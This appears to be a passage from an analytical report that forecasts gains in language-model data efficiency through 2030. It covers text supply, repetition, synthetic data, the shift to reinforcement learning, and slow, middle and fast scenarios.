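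Stricter filtering leaves less text, so a run of the same length must repeat it more often, and later repetitions add less. By the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, with R* at 15.4, training on 10 trillion loosely filtered tokens for four epochs is equivalent to training on 37 trillion fresh tokens. If a strict filter keeps only 1 trillion of them, the same run needs 40 epochs and is equivalent to about 15 trillion fresh tokens of the better text. If each of those is worth two ordinary tokens, the total is 30 trillion, less than without the strict filter. Multiplying a quality gain of two by a repetition gain of 3.7 would overestimate the total at 75 trillion.

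Even methods that don't compete produce a smaller gain together than their separate gains would predict. In the compute-efficiency experiments of Patel and Han and of Gundlach and colleagues, combining methods kept about 70% of the sum of their separate gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The plausible multipliers for the largest general corpora were 1.2 to 1.8 for rewriting, 1 to 2 for extra compute, 1.0 to 1.2 for distillation and 1.0 to 1.1 for new objectives. Multiplied together, they give 1.2 to 4.8. If data-efficiency gains combine in the same way, they give a total multiplier of 1.1 to 3.0, with a middle value of about 1.8. That would cover less than a year of fourfold annual growth.

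### What forecasters have published

Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of data efficiency, and no forecasting platform appears to have a question about it. The published forecasts cover compute and the supply of text, and mention data efficiency mainly as a reason not to worry.

Villalobos and colleagues include no gain in learning per token in their forecast, except from repetition. They note that the compute needed for a given performance falls 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year, partly because models use data better. They say this could be fast enough to make up for the missing text. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would require about 72% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to come from using fewer tokens. An even split between tokens and parameters would cut the tokens needed by a factor of only 1.6 a year. They don't know the real share.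 They are optimistic because they expect spending on data and data research to rise steeply once text becomes the bottleneck.

They also cite the closest thing to a published probability, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% chance that AI scaling would stagnate for lack of data. His estimate allowed for every way around the shortage, not just data efficiency, so we can't infer from it how fast data efficiency will grow.

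Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that training runs would use up the indexed web's text in about five years if compute kept growing fourfold a year. Including images, video and audio, it estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens would be available by 2030. The top of that range assumes 100 tokens for each image or second of video, a doubling of the whole stock by 2030, and ten epochs of training on the fifth of the data left after filtering, but no improvement in learning methods.

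The same report left synthetic text out of its estimate but worked out how much compute it might take. In its example, a new model trains with ten times the compute of the model that writes its text. Having the older model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute per token and, on Epoch AI's earlier estimate, improves its output as much as ten times the training compute would. Writing the corpus then takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. Epoch AI calls this calculation very speculative.

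Both Epoch AI reports conclude that a shortage of text won't stop scaling before 2030. The 2024 report projects that electricity and chips will limit the largest runs first, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 2025 report projects that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOP and that human text will run out before 2030, with synthetic and non-text data filling the gap.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), a summary of the international scientific assessment of the same name, lists a slowdown or plateau by 2030 among several possible paths for AI capabilities. These paths cover capabilities as a whole, so they don't imply a particular rate of growth in data efficiency.

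Patel and Han forecast that if synthetic data can't enlarge the corpus without harming models, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, since nobody can keep improving the selection of data from a fixed web forever. They say they have no particular reason to expect this. They also relay an argument by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could speed up work on corpora because they can test each change simply by training on the new data.

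Q Labs has the boldest target, a multiplier of 100. At full scale, that would cover almost seven years of fourfold growth. On the 100-million-token benchmark, it would mean cutting the loss by a further 0.4 to 0.5, if the curve behind the earlier multipliers continues. The loss fell by about 0.4 in total between the first baseline in February 2026 and the best result in June, and the later gains took far more compute than the earlier ones.

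### Does progress still depend on pretraining text?

All these calculations assume that pretraining compute keeps growing, but developers have been moving compute to reinforcement learning, which needs very little human text. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-written tokens to train its R1 model to reason, and that the model generated trillions of tokens from them, on the order of 100,000 for every human-written one.

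Some developers have gone further and cut back on pretraining. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concludes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international scientific assessment also finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training.

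If developers move half of their training compute to reinforcement learning, the text that a compute-optimal run needs falls by only 29% (1 − 1/√2). This one-time reduction delays the shortage by about half a year. A lasting effect requires pretraining compute to keep growing more slowly than total training compute. If pretraining compute doubled each year, for example, the required gain in data efficiency would fall from a factor of 1.94 a year to 1.37.

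Reinforcement learning can also raise the demand for text. A model generates huge numbers of tokens during this training, which Patel and Han give as one reason developers overtrain frontier models so heavily. If a developer halves pretraining compute but uses five times as many tokens per parameter, the text requirement rises by a factor of √(5/2) ≈ 1.6.

How much pretraining text reinforcement learning can replace also depends on the ability. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It doesn't teach a model facts that appear nowhere in its training, and Epoch AI notes early evidence that a model's own output can only reflect what it learned in pretraining. Search tools may also reduce the need for pretraining text, because a model that can look up a page doesn't have to memorise it. Progress on checkable tasks could therefore continue for years with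 little new text, while broad knowledge and less checkable skills, such as writing well, still depend on pretraining.

### Three cases to 2030

For a date as near as 2030, the level of data efficiency matters more than its yearly growth. Epoch AI gives two figures for training compute in 2030, 10²⁹ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a compute-optimal run needs about 580 trillion tokens at the first and 820 trillion at the second. The effective stock of text, including useful repetition, was 300 trillion tokens in 2024 and would reach about 360 trillion by 2030. Data efficiency therefore has to reach only 1.6 to 2.3 times what good repetition provides.

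The gain needed in data efficiency is much smaller than the yearly rate suggests, for two reasons. The stock of text lasts until about 2028, and Epoch AI's figures imply that training compute grows about threefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. The size of the stock is the larger uncertainty. Data efficiency must rise by a factor of 4.8 to 6.8 if the stock is 100 trillion tokens, the bottom of its range, but developers need no gain before 2030 if it is 1,000 trillion, the top.

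The table shows the fastest that pretraining compute could grow from Grok 4 to mid-2030 without the largest run needing more text than is available, for different gains in data efficiency from now on. The last column assumes five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.

| Case | Gain in data efficiency per year | Multiplier by mid-2030 | Supported compute growth, 20 tokens per parameter | Supported compute growth, 100 tokens per parameter |
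|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 0% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Slow | 11% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 30% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Fast | 85% | 10 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

In the slow case, training recipes keep improving at their past rate, and none of the small-corpus methods carries over to large corpora. Rewriting text turns out to help mostly because the output resembles benchmark questions, and ensembles need more parameters per token than is practical. Text starts to limit pretraining around 2029, and developers respond with larger models, images and video, and more reinforcement learning. The clearest sign would be an open experiment on at least 100 billion unique tokens in which the best combination of methods beats four well-tuned epochs by a factor of less than 1.2. Another would be reports from developers that their models are growing while the number of unique tokens stays flat and scores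 on factual questions stop rising.

The middle case multiplies the combined gain of 1.8 by the 1.5 from the past rate, for a total of about 2.7. It assumes that developers can rewrite text at scale without model collapse, that distillation becomes routine, and that larger models make heavier regularization worthwhile. The last assumption is plausible by 2030. At 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and four epochs, a developer could train about 0.8 parameters for each of 100 trillion unique tokens, roughly the ratio at which heavy weight decay began to help in small models. In this case, the text would last until 2030 if compute grew as Epoch AI projects and developers stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, but it would fall short with heavy overtraining. To confirm this case, a developer would have to disclose how many unique tokens it used in a run of several trillion and show, with the same model size and held-out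 text, that its methods worked as well as training on about twice as much text.

The fast case requires someone to find a method that gives a gain similar to the ensembles' with far fewer parameters per token. Multiplying the ensembles' 5.17 by the further 1.5 from rewriting gives 7.8, and steady progress on recipes would take that to 10 or more. But at the parameter-to-token ratios Kim and colleagues used, training even five models on 10 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than either projection for 2030.

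Automated research could speed up gains in data efficiency. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the nanogpt speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. By April 2026, AI agents had set four recent records. Muon, an optimizer from the contest, has been used to train frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so small contests can produce methods that scale. METR cautions that the agents may have encountered relevant ideas in their training data. The contest also rewards speed and supplies plenty of fresh text, so it doesn't directly test data efficiency. A July 2026 report on Epoch AI's list argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing and recombining their work.

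Magic's announcement, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), hints at what a fast case might look like. The AI company says it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $500,000. If Magic kept the same number of tokens per active parameter, that implies √50 ≈ 7 times fewer tokens, or under 5 trillion. If the saving came from using parameters better, the token count may hardly have fallen. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. A replication that reported unique tokens would be an early sign of the fast case, as would a Slowrun-style method that kept a multiplier above three on 100 billion tokens with less than half a parameter per token.
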